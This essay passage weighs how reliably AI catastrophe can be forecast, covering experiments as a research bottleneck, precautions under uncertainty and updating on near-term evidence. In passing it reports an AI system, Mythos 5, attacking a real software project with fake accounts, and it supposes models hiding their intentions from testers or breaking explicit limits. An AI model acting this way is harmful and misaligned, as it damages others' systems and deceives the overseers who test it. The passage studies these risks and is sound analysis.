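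Norton also describes how scientists correct mistakes by going back through the steps that led to a result. Edwin Hubble's distances to the galaxies were wrong, and astronomers traced the error to assumptions about a type of star. Such corrections are a good answer to the claim that prediction must fail, but they are less reassuring about AI. Hubble's error harmed nobody while astronomers looked for it. People cannot learn from a mistake that kills them, so they have to find the errors in their forecasts while AI systems are still too weak for those errors to be dangerous. Norton's account doesn't guarantee that evidence from weak systems will be enough to reveal them.

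### Whether experiments will hold AI back

The contest entrant also drew a hopeful conclusion from Hume. If all knowledge of causes comes from experience, even a superintelligence could not work out how to build deadly machines by thinking alone. It would need experiments and data, and these take time.

Mathematics is an exception, because Hume classed its truths as relations of ideas, which can be established without experiments. AI has made major progress in mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with its size. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous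 conjecture about prime numbers.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain who study matters of fact. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

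This contrast closely fits Hume's division. But the survey records what scientists said about their work with present tools, so it is only modest evidence about what would be difficult for a much more capable system.

Experiments can be a bottleneck that limits how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and four of experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project finishes in 4.6 months, a little over twice as fast. Even if the thinking takes no time, the project still takes four months. But if AI thinks ten times faster and also chooses experiments so well that it needs only half as many, the project finishes in 2.6 months, nearly four times as fast.

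According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), Cowen predicts that human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising economic growth from about 2% a year to about 2.5%. After 20 years, that extra half a percentage point a year would make the economy about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. He also expects running experiments and gathering data for AI to become two big new kinds of job.

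The entrant was right that the need for experiments will hold AI back in some fields, but this gives limited protection. A drug trial takes years because patients take years to get better or worse. An experiment on software may take minutes, and AI research consists largely of experiments on computers. A system can also do harm using existing knowledge. When Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026, it used familiar tricks, including fake accounts.

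### Acting without a reliable number

People often have to act before they know how likely a disaster is, but they may not need a precise figure. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $1 trillion loss by a fifth. The precaution is worth the money if the chance of that loss without it is above 0.5%. Two people who put the risk from AI at 2% and 20% can therefore agree on the precaution.

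Chappell (2026), in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, makes a minimal argument of this sort. He thinks that even a 1% chance of people building something within a decade that humanity might not survive deserves urgent research and precautions. One commenter replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%. Chappell answered that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of surprising progress, which seems right. The commenter's other objection, that people may be unable to do useful research on technology that doesn't exist yet, is better. Even when the stakes are high, the claim that a precaution works, such as the claim in the example above that it cuts the risk by a fifth, is a claim about cause and effect and needs evidence like any other.

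In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to basing a burdensome ban on someone's 10% estimate of existential risk. It has less force against independent testing or a reliable way to stop a system mid-task, since these would also help against the kinds of AI misconduct researchers have already seen.

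Forecasters can make their estimates more useful by stating beforehand what would change them. This also exposes inconsistencies, because today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Someone who sees a 10% chance of evidence that would justifiably raise their estimate of catastrophe to 5% cannot consistently put it below 0.5% now. The same rule can be used to calculate how much an estimate should fall if the feared evidence doesn't appear. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 2%, and would raise it to 10% if the next generation of models hid their intentions from testers, which she thinks is 10% likely. If that doesn't happen, she should lower her estimate to about 1.1%.

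People who disagree can look for such tests together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. They can't wait a century to find out who was right, so they need earlier events about which the two sides make different predictions.

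To test fears about AI, Cowen has challenged the people who hold them to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that most of the investment advice he has had from such people was optimistic, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice paid off, but it tested their view of AI's growth, not of its dangers. Markets are a poor way to test a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be alive to profit if it were correct.

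A forecaster can predict how often the next models will break explicit limits in a hundred simulated exercises, or whether scientists' backlogs of untested hypotheses will have grown by next September, and soon learn whether she was right. Strong general forecasting records have been a poor guide to accuracy about AI before, so a run of successes would mostly be evidence about her next few forecasts of the same kind. If she also has a view about 2050, she can say which of these near-term results it implies and lower her confidence in it if they don't occur.
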